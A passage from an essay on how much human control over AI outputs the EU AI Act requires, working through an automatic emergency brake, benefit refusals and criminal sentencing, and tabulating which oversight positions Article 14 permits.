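The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different levels of control. The argument against control is mainly against operators changing individual outputs, while the argument from accountability mainly supports control by the organisation and the public over a system's limits and use. A person can consistently hold that the agency must control its software and that case handlers should leave some of the software's outputs alone. The arguments still conflict where the affected person has a claim to a human decision, because control at a higher level can't satisfy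 that claim.

### A brake, a benefit and a prison sentence

An automatic emergency brake may use AI to recognise a child in the road. At 50 kilometres an hour, a driver who needs one second to react travels about 14 metres before braking, so requiring her to approve the braking would defeat the system's purpose. The system doesn't assess anyone's conduct or character, so nobody has a plausible claim to a human decision. People also broadly agree on what a bad outcome is. The driver may still need a way to override the brake if it reacts to a shadow on a motorway.

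People remain in control of the brake in other ways. Engineers set when it acts, authorities approve the vehicle, and legislators have required emergency braking in new cars. Under Article 2(2), the AI Act largely leaves cars to the EU's vehicle legislation, so Article 14 does not apply to this brake directly. The brake is still a clear example of technology that serves human well-being without the operator deciding each action.

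A benefit refusal is a harder case because it can raise different kinds of question. If the law denies a benefit to anyone who earns more than €2,000 a month, software can compare the figures, and an official has little to decide unless the figures are wrong. If the law also allows payment in cases of "particular hardship", somebody has to judge whether caring for a sick parent qualifies. There may be no agreed correct answer, and without one nobody can show that software does better. The applicant also has a stronger claim to a person's attention, because the outcome depends on how someone weighs her circumstances.

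The agency could let software grant the clear cases and have case handlers decide on hardship. They could also review every proposed refusal, because an applicant who is already short of money may not be able to wait for a hearing. But a human decision before each refusal would be worth little if the case handler had no time to read the application. An official with enough time might then show the applicant more respect by holding a prompt hearing.

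The case for human control over individual decisions is strongest in criminal sentencing. A court that sends someone to prison takes away her liberty and condemns what she did. People disagree about how to weigh remorse, deterrence and the victim's suffering, so nobody can call software's sentences "better" without taking a position on a moral question. Judges also usually have time to think. Software might still make sentences more consistent, which matters to defendants too, but a judge can use it to compare similar cases without giving up the decision.

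The Act comes close to this position. *Recital 61* allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, and states that final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* nevertheless lists systems that draft judgments among its examples of high-risk AI, so a court may use such a system if it meets the requirements. It is uncertain whether sentencing is still human-driven when a judge signs a persuasive draft. If judges respond to an AI system's reasons as the participants in Venerina and colleagues' experiment did, a judge could have full legal control while the draft largely determines the sentence. Recording her own provisional view before opening the draft would better protect her from its influence.

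### Which positions does the Act permit?

Article 14 does not use the word "control" except in the phrase "border control", as the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page shows. It requires that people can oversee the system effectively and lists abilities that amount to some control over outputs. For high-risk systems to which the article applies, the positions in the debate fare as follows:

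| Position | Under the Act |
|---|---|
| A person must decide every case | A deployer may choose this, but the Act does not generally require it |
| Software may decide if people monitor it and can correct it | Permitted if the oversight is effective and commensurate with the risks |
| Nobody may override the software, because it is more accurate | Not permitted as a general rule, though arguable for single steps |
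| Good results make human oversight unnecessary | Not permitted |
| The public must approve the system before use | Not required by the Act, but other laws may require it |

Laux partly supports the third position. He reads the powers to override and stop a system as a sign that people must have ultimate authority over outcomes. But he also thinks a system could lawfully block human input at some steps in a longer chain of decisions, because the Act recognises safety as a reason for oversight. That argument is weaker now that the legislator has dropped Parliament's exception for harmful interventions. A provider would also have to show that the block is proportionate and that the overseer can still oversee the system effectively. Software that restricted a case handler to a set of answers would face the same test, and would be legally safer if she could reject all of them.

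The AI Act leaves much of the dispute over benefit decisions to other law. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* points out that the Act has no chapter on public authorities. The Act does not directly address what legal basis they need for automated decisions, how they may use AI for discretionary decisions, or when a human must review a decision before it reaches a court. An applicant who wants a human decision on her hardship claim therefore has to look to national administrative law and Article 22 of the GDPR, which the Act leaves intact.

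The harmonised standard can't create a right to a human decision either. It can require software that lets a person take the decision where the law gives someone that right, for example by holding the system's refusal until an official has entered her own decision. Recital 27 encourages standards bodies to take the expert group's principles into account "as appropriate", which gives them a reason to include dignity and autonomy but doesn't require them to put a human in charge of every output.
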